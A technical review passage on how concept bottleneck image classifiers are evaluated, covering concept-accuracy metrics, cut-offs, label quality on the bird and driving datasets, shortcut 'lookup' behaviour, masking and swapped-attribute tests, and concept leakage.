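Concept accuracy, as Koh and colleagues define it, is the mean of the first measure over all K concepts:

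(1/K) · Σⱼ (TPⱼ + TNⱼ) / N

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the group of images with the concept and the group without it, however rare the concept is. F1 leaves out true negatives (TN), so a model gets no credit for correctly labeling the many images that lack the concept.

A stricter measure is the share of images on which every concept is right:

(1/N) · Σᵢ [1 if all K predictions for image i are right, otherwise 0]

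Mean accuracy is a poor guide to the share of photographs with every concept correct. With 112 concepts and 97 per cent accuracy, a model makes about 3.4 errors per photograph on average. If the errors were independent, only about 3 per cent of photographs would have none (0.97¹¹² ≈ 0.03). If they all fell on a fifth of the photographs, at about 17 errors each, 80 per cent would have none. Errors are likely to cluster somewhat with class-level labels, because a model that mistakes one species for another tends to get several attributes wrong at once.

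### Choosing a cut-off

All of these measures except AUC need yes-or-no answers, so someone has to choose a cut-off for the soft scores. Suppose three of ten photographs show a yellow belly. A model scores those photographs 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and the other seven 0.30 or less. Its AUC is a perfect 1, because every yellow-bellied bird ranks above every other bird. But at the usual cut-off of 0.5, all ten photographs count as "absent", so the model's accuracy is 70 per cent and its F1 is 0. A cut-off of 0.33 would make all ten answers correct.

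The training method can also change what a score of 0.5 means. Koh and colleagues give the rarer "present" labels more weight in the concept loss, so that the model doesn't mostly answer "absent". If a "present" label counts w times as much as an "absent" one, the model learns to output wp / (wp + 1 − p) for a concept whose true probability is p. With w = 9, the output reaches 0.5 when p is only 0.1. The same cut-off of 0.5 can therefore correspond to very different probabilities in different papers.

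AUC avoids the problem only when calculated from the soft scores. Converting the scores to 0 and 1 first makes AUC identical to balanced accuracy.

### What does "always absent" score?

In the published counts for BDD-OIA, the label "obstacle: person" applies to 163 of 22,924 clips. This count may belong to a different label, but the arithmetic would be the same. A model that never predicts the label is right on the other 22,761 clips, which gives it an accuracy of 99.3 per cent. Its F1 is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent.

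A second model that found 80 of the 163 cases and raised 80 false alarms would make 83 + 80 = 163 errors, as many as the first model. Its accuracy would therefore also be 99.3 per cent, even though it found about half the cases and the first model found none. Its F1 would be 0.50 and its balanced accuracy 74 per cent.

On CUB, guessing "absent" for every label scores about 80 per cent by the estimate given earlier, so a concept accuracy of 97 per cent is about 17 points better than the constant guess. Koh and colleagues' average imbalance of 1 to 9 might suggest that the constant guess scores 90 per cent, which would make the margin only 7 points, but an average of ratios can be misleading. For example, if one attribute applies to 5 per cent of species (1 to 19) and another to half of them (1 to 1), the average ratio is 1 to 10, yet 27.5 per cent of the labels are "present".

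### Averaging over concepts or pooling all predictions

For accuracy, it makes no difference whether one averages over concepts or pools all the predictions, since every concept has the same number of images. For F1 it can make a large difference. Consider two driving explanations:

| | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light is green | 300 | 50 | 50 | 0.86 |
| On the left-turn lane | 1 | 4 | 9 | 0.13 |
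| Mean of the two F1 scores | | | | 0.50 |
| F1 from the pooled counts | 301 | 54 | 59 | 0.84 |

The model is nearly useless on the rare explanation, which drags down the mean but hardly affects the pooled score.

Papers on BDD-OIA usually report both the mean and the overall F1. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) follows Xu and colleagues in calling the mean mF1 and the overall score F1-all. It describes F1-all as an average "over all the predictions", which could mean pooling the counts or calculating an F1 for each image and averaging those. The two methods can give different results, and papers that report F1-all may not all use the same one.

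### Results on birds

The table below compares results on CUB from 2020 to 2026. One source, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025), used only the concepts from twelve randomly chosen groups of attributes. CBM-AUC, Sawada and Nakamura's model, supplements the 112 named concepts with unnamed ones learned without labels.

| Source | Model | Concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
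|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | CBM, independent | Class-level | 96.6% | 76.0% |
| Koh and colleagues | CBM, sequential | Class-level | 96.6% | 75.7% |
| Koh and colleagues | CBM, joint | Class-level | 96.9% | 80.1% |
| Sawada and Namamura | CBM-AUC | Class-level | 97.2% | 82.3% |
| Almudévar and colleagues | CBM | Twelve groups | 96.3% | 77.6% |
| Almudévar and colleagues | Minimal CBM | Twelve groups | 95.8–96.3% | 73.5–78.3% |
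| Saralajew and colleagues | CBM | Class-level | 94.8% | 72.6% |
| Saralajew and colleagues | CEM | Class-level | 94.9% | 76.9% |
| Saralajew and colleagues | CBM | Instance-level | 80.2% | 58.2% |
| Saralajew and colleagues | CEM | Instance-level | 79.8% | 67.5% |
| Alshami and colleagues | CBM | Class-level | 95% | 70% |
| Alshami and colleagues | CEM | Class-level | 96% | 73% |
| Alshami and colleagues | Minimal CBM | Class-level | 72% | 74% |

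With class-level labels, concept accuracy has stayed at about 95 to 97 per cent since 2020, except for the minimal CBM in the last row. Alshami and colleagues also tested three models with hard scores, and all reached 96 per cent. Nearly all models score within two points of each other, so the measure no longer separates good designs from bad ones.

Even a network that was never trained on concepts does fairly well. Koh and colleagues took an ordinary species classifier and fitted a linear probe to it, a simple formula that predicts each concept from the network's internal activity. The probe was right on 90.7 per cent of labels, compared with 97 per cent for the CBMs. The constant guess is right on 80 per cent, so the probe makes about half as many errors as the constant guess, and the CBMs make about one sixth as many.

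The October 2026 audit by Saralajew and colleagues also reports AUC. With class-level labels, the CBM scored 89 per cent and the CEM 90 per cent. With instance-level labels, these scores fell to 64 and 67 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The accuracy of about 80 per cent on instance-level labels makes the models look better than they are, because always answering "absent" would score about 75 per cent.

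The two measures rank the models in opposite orders on instance-level labels. The audit's third network, which computes each concept from a small patch of the image, had the lowest accuracy (74.8 per cent) and the highest AUC (70.2 per cent), while the CBM had the highest accuracy and the lowest AUC. The patch network's accuracy is about what a model would get by always answering "absent", but by AUC it is the best of the three at telling photographs with an attribute from photographs without it.

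### The minimal CBM's low score

In the November 2026 results of Alshami and colleagues, the minimal CBM (MCBM) has the best task accuracy on CUB, 74 per cent, and by far the lowest concept accuracy, 72 per cent. The abbreviation could be mistaken for "Matryoshka" models, which the same benchmark tests separately. Those models learn nested sets of concepts without labels.

An ordinary CBM trains each concept score to predict its concept, but this training doesn't stop the score from carrying other information. Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the score towards 3 when the label is "present" and towards −3 when it is "absent". The closer a score stays to those two values, the less other information it can carry. In their own tests, the penalty barely reduced concept accuracy. With the strongest penalty, the model got 95.8 per cent of labels right on CUB, compared with 96.3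 per cent for an ordinary CBM.

A badly placed cut-off could explain the 72 per cent only if it was too low, because one that was too high would at worst turn every answer into "absent" and score about 80 per cent. The benchmark's results on Pascal-Part, a set of photographs with labelled object parts, also suggest a cut-off that was too low. The minimal CBM scored 77 per cent there, while the other models scored 96 or 97. Alshami and colleagues' counts of how many training images show each part imply that "always absent" would score about 91 per cent. Since only about 9 labels in 100 were "present" and the minimal CBM got 23 in 100 wrong, at least 14 of those errors must have been false alarms.

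Another clue is that the model's yes-or-no answers were unstable. On bird images with one attribute swapped for another, the spread in its detection rate for the new attribute was 18 points, compared with less than 2 for every other model. On PartImageNet, however, its concept accuracy was a normal 98 per cent.

This doesn't prove that the cut-off was at fault. Alshami and colleagues used the same targets of 3 and −3, so any sensible cut-off would easily separate scores that were close to their targets. The scores may have missed their targets, or the linear step that turns them into concept predictions may have trained badly. The model's AUC would help to decide. If it matched the other models' AUC, the scores would rank the images properly and the cut-off would be to blame. Until someone reports it, the 72 per cent is weak evidence that a model can be the best at naming birds while getting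 its concepts wrong.

### Results on driving scenes

Scores on BDD-OIA are much lower. The table gives F1 scores for the 21 explanations and the four actions. The first row shows what a model would score by answering "present" for every explanation on every clip, which is the constant guess with the highest F1. For a concept that applies to a share p of the clips, that guess has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). The averages come from applying this formula to the published counts.

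| Model | Explanations, mF1 | Explanations, F1-all | Actions, mF1 | Actions, F1-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "present" | 0.20 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Xu and colleagues, whole scene only | 0.180 | 0.331 | 0.392 | 0.601 |
| Xu and colleagues, scene and objects | 0.208 | 0.422 | 0.718 | 0.734 |
| CBM, from Sawada and Namamura | 0.292 | 0.412 | 0.610 | 0.661 |
| CBM-AUC, from Sawada and Namamura | 0.342 | 0.522 | 0.658 | 0.704 |

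By mF1, the full network from Xu and colleagues explains its actions barely better than the constant guess, although its F1-all is twice as high. It has probably learned the common explanations and misses most of the rare ones. The full network is slightly ahead of the CBM by F1-all but well behind it by mF1, so the choice of average also decides which model ranks higher.

CBM-AUC has the best explanation scores in the table. Sawada and Nakamura designed it because 21 concepts leave out much of what a driver takes into account. It learns nine unnamed concepts alongside the 21 named ones, and a second part of the network sets the weight of every concept separately for each image. The explanation scores cover only the named concepts. CBM-AUC's F1-all for explanations is 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the CBM, and its action scores are also higher. The unnamed concepts are hard to interpret. For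 example, Sawada and Nakamura found one that responded to traffic signs, signals and the cars in front.

Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. In one frame, CBM-AUC predicted the labelled explanations correctly but could also output "no lane on the left", which did not look wrong to Sawada and Nakamura. That label was missing from the frame, so the score would count the output as a false alarm.

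### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

The backbone, the large pretrained network that first processes the image, can affect the score more than the method under test. Sawada and Nakamura's main BDD-OIA results use Faster R-CNN, an object detector already trained on driving footage. When they replaced it with Inception-v3, a general image classifier, CBM-AUC's F1-all for explanations fell from 0.52 to 0.31, a drop about twice the gap between CBM-AUC and the CBM. On birds, Koh and colleagues used Inception-v3, Saralajew and colleagues used ResNet18 for their CBM and CEM, and Alshami and colleagues used the larger ResNet50.

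Smaller design choices can also have a large effect on concept accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues trained two versions of a ResNet50 model on the same class-level labels. The version that computed a separate set of features for each concept reached 95.8 per cent concept accuracy, while the version that used one set for all concepts reached 82.5 per cent.

Saralajew and colleagues used the bounding boxes that come with CUB to centre the photographs for their patch network on the bird. Their CBM and CEM received ordinary crops, which can cut off a tail or distort the bird's shape. The gap between the models' scores therefore reflects the crop and the backbone as well as the design.

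The amount of training data also varies. CUB's official split has 5,994 training and 5,794 test photographs, and researchers usually set aside about a fifth of the training photographs for validation. Koh and colleagues used such a validation set to choose their settings, then retrained on all 5,994 photographs. Alshami and colleagues list 4,796 training photographs, a fifth fewer. Koh and colleagues mostly chose their final model by task accuracy on the validation photographs, and Saralajew and colleagues by concept accuracy.

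Sawada and Namamura call their concept score on CUB a root mean squared error, but it may be the share of wrong labels. They list it beside Koh and colleagues' 0.031, which is the share of wrong labels. For yes-or-no predictions, a root mean squared error is the square root of that share, which would be 0.18. The 97.2 per cent for CBM-AUC in the bird table assumes that Sawada and Namamura's 0.028 is also a share of wrong labels.

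Some recent papers change the set of concepts used on BDD-OIA. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, for example, uses six instead of 21. Merging several explanations into one concept makes that concept more common, so even always guessing "present" gets a higher F1. A score on six concepts can therefore exceed every number in the driving table even if the model is no better at recognizing concepts.

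It is safest to compare scores between models from the same paper that use the same labels, backbone and crops. Even then, Saralajew et al. and Alshami et al. averaged over only three training runs, so a difference of half a point means little.

### Concepts from a language model

Many newer CBMs don't use human concept labels. Some use a language model to list useful properties for each class, then use a vision-language model such as CLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image, to judge whether each property applies. Others find recurring patterns in a network's activity and name them afterwards. Alshami and colleagues report task accuracy for five models without human concept labels, as high as 86 per cent on CUB, but don't report concept accuracy for them.

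Concept accuracy needs a human label c for every prediction ĉ, and these models have no such labels. CUB's 112 attributes can't always serve as the labels, because a language model may propose a concept that matches none of them, such as "looks like a small hawk". Someone could match the closest pairs by hand, but the score would then depend partly on the matching. A linear probe can test whether the network's activity contains CUB's attributes, as Sawada and Namamura did for a model trained without concept labels. But this only shows what can be extracted from the network, not whether the concept it calls "curved beak" responds to curved beaks.

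A paper can still report a concept accuracy for concepts of this kind. Almudévar and colleagues report 84.8 per cent for a CBM on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, using attributes from the language model GPT-3. CIFAR-10 has no human attribute labels, so this figure measures agreement with machine-generated labels. Measuring concept accuracy in the usual sense would require people to label a sample of the test images for the model's own list of concepts.

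## Can a model score well on bird attributes without looking at them?

A model can score well without looking at the attributes if the labels are class-level. Every photograph of a crow has the same 112 labels, so a model that recognises the crow can output the crow's list and get every label right, even if the wing is out of sight. Saralajew and colleagues compare this to using the species as the key to a lookup table. The network only has to respond to something that identifies the species, such as the shape of the head, and to have learned which attributes go with it. It doesn't need to contain an actual table or name the species first.

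CUB makes it easy for a model to learn to infer attributes from species. Its 112 yes-or-no attributes allow 2¹¹² combinations, but the class-level training labels contain at most 200, one per species. A model that doesn't distinguish "has a blue crown" from "belongs to a species with a blue crown" therefore loses no accuracy when scored against these labels.

### How high would a lookup score?

Suppose a model recognises the species in a share a of the test photographs. When it guesses the wrong species, the true species and the guessed one differ on d attributes on average. The model gets all 112 labels right on the first group of photographs and 112 − d right on the second, so its concept accuracy is

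a + (1 − a) × (112 − d)/112 = 1 − (1 − a) × d/112

If a = 0.75 and d = 20, the lookup scores 1 − 0.25 × 20/112, or about 95.5 per cent. Many published CBMs score no higher.

The value of 20 for d is an assumption. To calculate d exactly, we would need the class-level labels and a record of which species a given model confuses. If about 20 per cent of the labels are "present", as estimated earlier, two species picked at random differ on at most about 36 attributes on average (112 × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Models mostly confuse species that look alike, so d should be lower than that. Even with d = 36, the lookup would score 92 per cent.

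Running the formula backwards gives the d at which a pure lookup would have exactly the scores that researchers have published for real models.

| Model | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy | d needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, independent CBM | 76.0% | 96.6% | 16 |
| Koh and colleagues, joint CBM | 80.1% | 96.9% | 17 |
| Saralajew and colleagues, CBM | 72.6% | 94.8% | 21 |
| Saralajew and colleagues, CEM | 76.9% | 94.9% | 25 |
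| Alshami and colleagues, CBM | 70% | 95% | 19 |
| Alshami and colleagues, CEM | 73% | 96% | 17 |

All of these values are plausible for similar-looking species. A better classifier would score higher. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) used an ordinary species classifier that is right on 88 per cent of CUB's test photographs. With d = 20, combining that classifier with a table of attributes would give a concept accuracy of 97.9 per cent, higher than that of any concept model compared earlier, even though the classifier had not learned any attributes.

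A model could also take a similar shortcut without identifying the species, because attributes predict one another. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound on the error. Suppose a model already has the correct values of s attributes that are clues to the tail colour. If each clue is right at least 1 − α of the time and is present in at least a share β of the photographs, the model can predict the tail colour with an error of at most α + (1 − β)ˢ. With 15 clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the error is at most 8.5 per cent without looking at the tail. The second term treats the clues as independent, which bird attributes are not, so the bound is only a rough guide.

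None of this proves that real models use a lookup. A model that looked for each attribute in the image and sometimes made mistakes could get the same two scores, since in a CBM wrong attributes lead to wrong species. One result suggests that the models come close to a lookup but don't carry it out exactly. Saralajew and colleagues compared each attribute list predicted by a CEM with the nearest of the 200 correct lists. An exact lookup would always match one of the lists perfectly, but the CEM's predictions differed from the nearest list on 3.9 attributes on average.

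### Which part of the picture affects the score?

The earliest tests used saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how much it affects a score. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made these maps for CBMs trained on CUB, using photographs on which the models had predicted the concept correctly. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, gradually turns random noise into the photograph and adds up each pixel's effect on the score along the way. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three methods they tried.

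The results were similar for joint and independent training, so pressure from the species error can't be the only cause.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* that concepts with similar scores often had similar maps. On a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow, brown upperparts, a striped breast and a bill shorter than the head all had similar scores and maps. The researchers warn that viewing one map alone can mislead. Someone who saw only the breast map might think the model had found the stripes, when the same pixels also produced the bill score.

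These individual examples may not be representative. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the idea into a measurement using CUB's part keypoints. For each attribute present in a photograph, they make a heat map of the regions that affect its score, find the hottest point and draw a 90-by-90-pixel box around it. The prediction passes if the box contains the labelled position of the right body part. The final score is the pass rate, averaged over photographs and then over attributes.

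Ordinary CBMs passed between 11.7 and 26.2 per cent of the time, depending on which of eight backbones they used. If the images were 224 pixels square, the usual size for these networks, the box covers 16 per cent of the image, so a box placed at random would contain a given part about that often or less. By that estimate, the CBMs did little better than chance, and some did worse. The backbone with the best task accuracy, 81.5 per cent, had the lowest pass rate. However, the three lowest pass rates all came from vision transformers, and the heat-map method, Grad-CAM++, was designed for convolutional networks.

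Huang and colleagues also built a model that predicts attributes from local features of the image. It passed between 42.4 and 70.5 per cent of the time. But its maps come from those local features instead of Grad-CAM++, so the change in maps may explain some of the improvement.

Across the eight backbones, this model's task accuracy was 1.4 to 3.1 points higher than the ordinary CBM's. Identifying birds therefore doesn't require attribute scores that depend on the wrong part of the image.

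A general weakness of heat maps is that different methods give different answers. Alshami and colleagues measured this with the Energy Pointing Game, which scores a map by how much of it falls on the right part:

score = positive attribution inside the part's region / all positive attribution in the image

Attribution is the amount of influence the method assigns to each pixel. If a map spreads attribution evenly over the picture, its score equals the fraction of the picture that the region covers, so small parts tend to get low scores.

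| Attribution method | CBM on CUB | CEM on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The same CBM can seem to rely mostly on the correct part of the bird or mostly on the rest of the image, depending on the saliency method. The ranking of models also depends on the method. For the six models tested on CUB, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM was 0.54, and the correlation of either with Input × Gradient was −0.03, or practically no agreement. Margeloiu and colleagues had already suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit concept models. Heat maps can give reason to suspect a lookup, but they can't confirm it or rule it out.

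### A network that can be traced exactly

One of the networks in the October 2026 audit scores every patch of 33 by 33 pixels and keeps the highest score, so Saralajew and colleagues could see exactly which patch produced each attribute score without a heat map. They counted a score as correctly located if the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the labelled body part, in an image 224 pixels wide. A random point would be that close at most about 7 per cent of the time.

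The researchers trained the network on the same 112 attributes twice, once with class-level labels and once with the workers' original answers. The table gives the share of correctly located scores.

| Body part | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The left-hand column is what we would expect if the network usually looks at the head, whatever the attribute. Such a network would seem to locate head attributes well but would do worse than a random point on tail attributes. The head helps identify the species, and with class-level labels, a patch that identifies the species is enough to predict every attribute.

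With instance-level labels, the body score rises from 0.18 to 0.46 and the head score falls. Only the labels changed, so the original labels must have caused much of the reliance on the head.

A stricter test gave a smaller difference. It used pairs of attributes with the same description but different body parts, such as a white throat and a white belly, and checked whether the patch for an attribute was closer to the correct body part than to the other one. The network passed 51.9 per cent of the time with class-level labels and 56.9 per cent with instance-level labels, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

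This is the most direct evidence of where attribute scores come from, but the network tested is unusual. CBMs and CEMs combine information from the whole image, so their scores can't be traced in the same way. The test also covers only attributes that the network correctly predicted as present and parts that were visible.

### What happens when the part is hidden?

You can test any model by hiding a body part and checking whether the scores for that part's attributes change. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a CBM gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4 per cent, and still gave it 82.7 per cent after they removed the bird's head from the picture.

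Raman and colleagues ran this test across CUB. They blacked out the area around one body part at a time and recorded how much each attribute's score changed. If a model predicts tail colour from the tail, hiding the tail should change that score much more than hiding an unrelated part.

| Model | Average change, own part hidden | Average change, unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
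| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |

The CBM responded nearly as strongly when the mask covered the wrong part as when it covered the right one. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, the same test found a clearer gap for a CBM, 0.144 against 0.095, so the method can detect a difference when there is one.

Neither the colour nor the size of the mask seems to explain the result. Filling the area with the average colour produced a similar pattern. When Raman and colleagues enlarged the mask over the tail until its radius was 30 per cent of the image width, confident predictions about the tail still changed little.

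Saralajew and colleagues blurred the parts instead of blacking them out. Blurring the part an attribute describes lowered the CEM's score for that attribute by only 0.034 on average, compared with 0.031 for an unrelated part and 0.017 for a random area. But blurring the matching part changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases, so it removed something the model was using even though the attribute scores barely changed.

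The patch network's scores fell further, but they run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so the size of the fall isn't comparable with the CEM's. Hiding the head lowered head-attribute scores by 0.755, while hiding another part lowered that part's scores by only 0.135. This fits the finding that the network uses the head to predict attributes elsewhere on the bird.

Blurred and blacked-out birds are unlike anything in the training photographs, and Alshami and colleagues avoid such tests because the alterations can introduce artefacts. But an artefact would normally disturb a score, and here the scores moved surprisingly little. A more serious concern is that probabilities near 1 barely move even when the logit changes a lot. If a logit falls from 8 to 5, the evidence has weakened considerably, but the probability only drops from 0.9997 to 0.993. Some of the CEM's small changes in probability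 could hide larger changes in the logits, and reporting the logits would help to show how much the evidence weakened.

### Birds with one attribute swapped

When a bird's tail is hidden, inferring its colour from the species may be a model's best option. A visible tail of the wrong colour is a harder test, because the colour in the picture differs from the one the species would normally have. Bader and colleagues used an image generator to create such cases for their benchmark, SUB. It contains 38,400 synthetic pictures of 33 CUB species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

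When asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, the generator tends to produce an ordinary blue jay, because it has also learned what blue jays look like. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two pictures together from the same random noise, using one prompt for the blue jay with a yellow crown and another for any bird with a yellow crown. At each step the generator removes some noise from both pictures. Where the two planned changes are similar, the method replaces them with their average, which pulls the blue jay towards the yellow crown. The link between the pictures weakens over time so that each can develop its own details, and the second picture is discarded at the end.

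They made 500 pictures for each combination of species and attribute. A separate model that answers questions about images checked whether each picture showed the new attribute, and they kept the 50 pictures on which it was most confident. People then examined a sample and rejected unreliable attributes and combinations, leaving 768 combinations.

For each picture, the test checks whether the model predicts the new attribute and whether it still predicts the old one. A model that read attributes perfectly from the picture would score 100 per cent on the new attribute and 0 on the old, while one that only recognised the species and looked up its attributes would score 0 and 100. The table gives Bader and colleagues' results for the attributes that are also among CUB's usual 112.

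| Model | Predicts the new attribute | Still predicts the old attribute |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| CBM, joint | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| CBM, independent, instance-level labels | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| CBM, joint, instance-level labels | 27.1% | 32.9% |
| Human volunteers | 94.0% | 3.2% |

Every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. This comparison exaggerates the failure, because a coin toss would give "present" half the time, while most attributes are absent from most birds and models learn to predict "present" less often. One CBM with a separate network for each concept predicted the new attribute in only 0.4 per cent of pictures and never predicted the old one, yet it matched 79.4 per cent of CUB's own labels. By the earlier estimate, always predicting "absent" should score about the same.

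Comparing the two columns is more informative, since a general tendency to predict "absent" would lower both. The two CBMs trained on class-level labels predicted the missing attribute more often than the visible one, although they had matched about 97 per cent of the labels on ordinary CUB photographs.

The CEM was much better at dropping the old attribute, but it matched only 81.3 per cent of CUB's labels. CEMs in other papers matched about 95 per cent, so Bader and colleagues may have trained or scored theirs differently. Alshami and colleagues did not reproduce the CEM's advantage in their November 2026 rerun. Their CEM predicted the new attribute in 32.6 per cent of pictures and the old one in 47.7 per cent. All six models in the rerun detected the new attribute in 28 to 34 per cent of pictures, and each predicted the old one more often.

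These results don't fit a pure lookup either, which would have kept the old attribute nearly every time. The models may combine evidence from the image with what is typical of the species. Or a yellow crown may make the blue jay look like another species, so the model outputs that species' list of attributes. If that list includes a yellow crown, the model gets credit for the new attribute without having linked it to the crown.

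Models trained on photographs may also do worse on generated images for reasons unrelated to the swap. The volunteers confirmed that the new attributes are visible, although they had an easier task, choosing one attribute from a list instead of judging each separately. The pictures show the species less reliably. For 6 of the 33, people recognised the intended bird in half of the pictures or fewer. Bader and colleagues consider this acceptable because the test needs only the new attribute to be present, but it makes the lookup explanation harder to check. Testing the same models on generated birds with nothing swapped would be a useful control. If they still matched about 97 per cent of the labels, the synthetic style could not explain the lower scores.

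### Is it a mistake to infer an attribute from the species?

Raman and colleagues point out that some photographs in CUB hide the bird's tail but still have a label for its colour. A model has to infer the colour from what is visible, much as a birdwatcher who sees only a crow's head knows that its tail is black. The 82 per cent agreement between the two sets of labels suggests that a model that made no such inferences would score lower.

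Whether the inference is a mistake depends on whether the score is meant to describe the species or the photograph. A model can reasonably work out from the head that the species has a black tail, but it has no basis for saying that this photograph shows one. Most of the masking results are compatible with scores that describe the species. The SUB results are harder to excuse, because the birdwatcher would notice a yellow crown on a blue jay, as the volunteers nearly always did.

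The problem may lie more with the labels than with the models. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* that poor results on class-level labels could give the false impression that CBMs cannot use the right evidence. They call for tests on datasets that mark a concept as present only when it is visible.

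Training on CUB's instance-level labels gave mixed results. It made the patch network look at the body much more often for body attributes. On SUB, it cut the independent CBM's predictions of the old attribute from 48.4 to 26.4 per cent, but detection of the new one also fell, from 40.8 to 32.8 per cent. Part of the change may be that the model predicts "absent" more often. The labels are also noisy, and they still come from photographs in which nearly every blue jay has a blue crown.

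Better labels alone may not remove that association. Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar vision-language models, which learn from large collections of captioned images instead of CUB's labels. The models had to choose one attribute from a group, such as crown colours, or "none". The best model picked the new attribute in 46.8 per cent of pictures, compared with the 9.3 per cent expected from guessing. But the models also picked the old attribute in 18 to 27 per cent of pictures, two to three times the rate expected from guessing.

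A similar test could use real photographs instead of generated images. In some CUB species, males and females have different crowns but share a class-level label. Someone could label the visible crown in a few hundred photographs of these species and check whether a model's score follows the crown or the species.

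## Why can a bird classifier know more about the species than its concepts say?

A soft concept score can carry information about the species that a yes-or-no concept label can't express. Researchers call this leakage. It lets a model tell apart two species with identical concept labels without getting any concepts wrong.

Suppose two invented species, the marsh finch and the hill finch, share every attribute, including a black wing. The hill finch's wing is glossier, and the model is more confident that it is black.

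| | Marsh finch | Hill finch |
|---|---|---|
| Label for "black wing" | 1 | 1 |
| Concept score | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Score after a cut-off of 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| 15 − 10 × logit | 6.5 | −7.0 |

Both scores count as "present", so concept accuracy is 100 per cent. A label predictor that received only the labels would have to guess between the two finches. With the soft scores, a single linear layer can classify every bird correctly. If it uses the last row of the table as the marsh finch's total and 0 as the hill finch's, the correct species always has the higher total.

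Joint training encourages such a gap because it lowers the total loss. If both scores would otherwise be 0.9, lowering the marsh finch's to 0.7 raises the average concept penalty for the two species by about 0.13. At the weight of λ = 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for CUB, this adds only about 0.001 to the total loss. Telling the finches apart cuts the species penalty from 0.69, its value when the model guesses evenly between them, to almost nothing. Even a much larger λ might not prevent the model from encoding species this way, because scores of 0.89 and 0.90 would also distinguish the finches if the label predictor used larger weights.

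In sequential training, the species error isn't used to train the concept predictor, but the label predictor can still learn to tell the two finches apart by any difference in their concept scores. Independent training prevents that too, because the label predictor learns from the concept labels, which are 1 for both finches.

The finch example simplifies CUB, where every species has a different list of concepts if all 112 class-level labels are used. Two species can have identical lists when a model uses fewer concepts or when the labels come from individual photographs.

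### The first demonstrations

Concept scores can carry extra information about the final label even when the concept predictor is trained separately, although early work blamed joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. One network learned the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every image. A second network then learned to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. The concept labels contain no information about whether a digit is odd or even, so accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it was 69 per cent.

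A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between "present" and "absent", so two images on the same side get different scores if one is closer. The "is a 4" scores largely followed the direction in which the images varied most, with a correlation of −0.72, and position along that direction is enough to predict whether the digit is odd or even 86 per cent of the time.

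A second experiment left out a concept that the task needed. The task was to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only the first two. When exactly one of those is positive, the answer depends on the third. A classifier given the two true labels therefore reached an AUC of only 0.875, while a jointly trained CBM reached 0.999. Each of the CBM's two concept scores predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't fix this, because the unit often failed to learn that concept and sometimes encoded information about the other two.

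In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez described a case much like the finches. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, but a model can score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs. They recommended hard scores, which remove such differences, and looked for ways to recover the accuracy that hard models lose.

Havasi and colleagues traced that loss to two causes. First, hard models usually predict each concept separately, so they can't represent that fur and scales rarely occur together. To address this, they predicted the concepts one at a time, using the earlier predictions to make each new one. Second, the concepts may not contain enough information. To address this, they added a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns and a user can switch off.

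Hard, yes-or-no concept scores can still leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the digit images. Although each answer reveals little, several together can sort the images into many groups.

### When the concepts are right but too few

A model that can use only its named concepts can classify poorly even when it predicts those concepts well. On PartImageNet, the hard models that Alshami and colleagues tested got 98 per cent of the part labels right but at most 10 per cent of the classes. Even the true part labels support a class accuracy of only about 12 per cent.

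Many classes share the same parts, as two breeds of dog both have a head, a body, legs and a tail. If the classes were equally common and every image of a class had the same labels, an accuracy of 12 per cent would mean that the labels divided the 158 classes into only about 19 groups.

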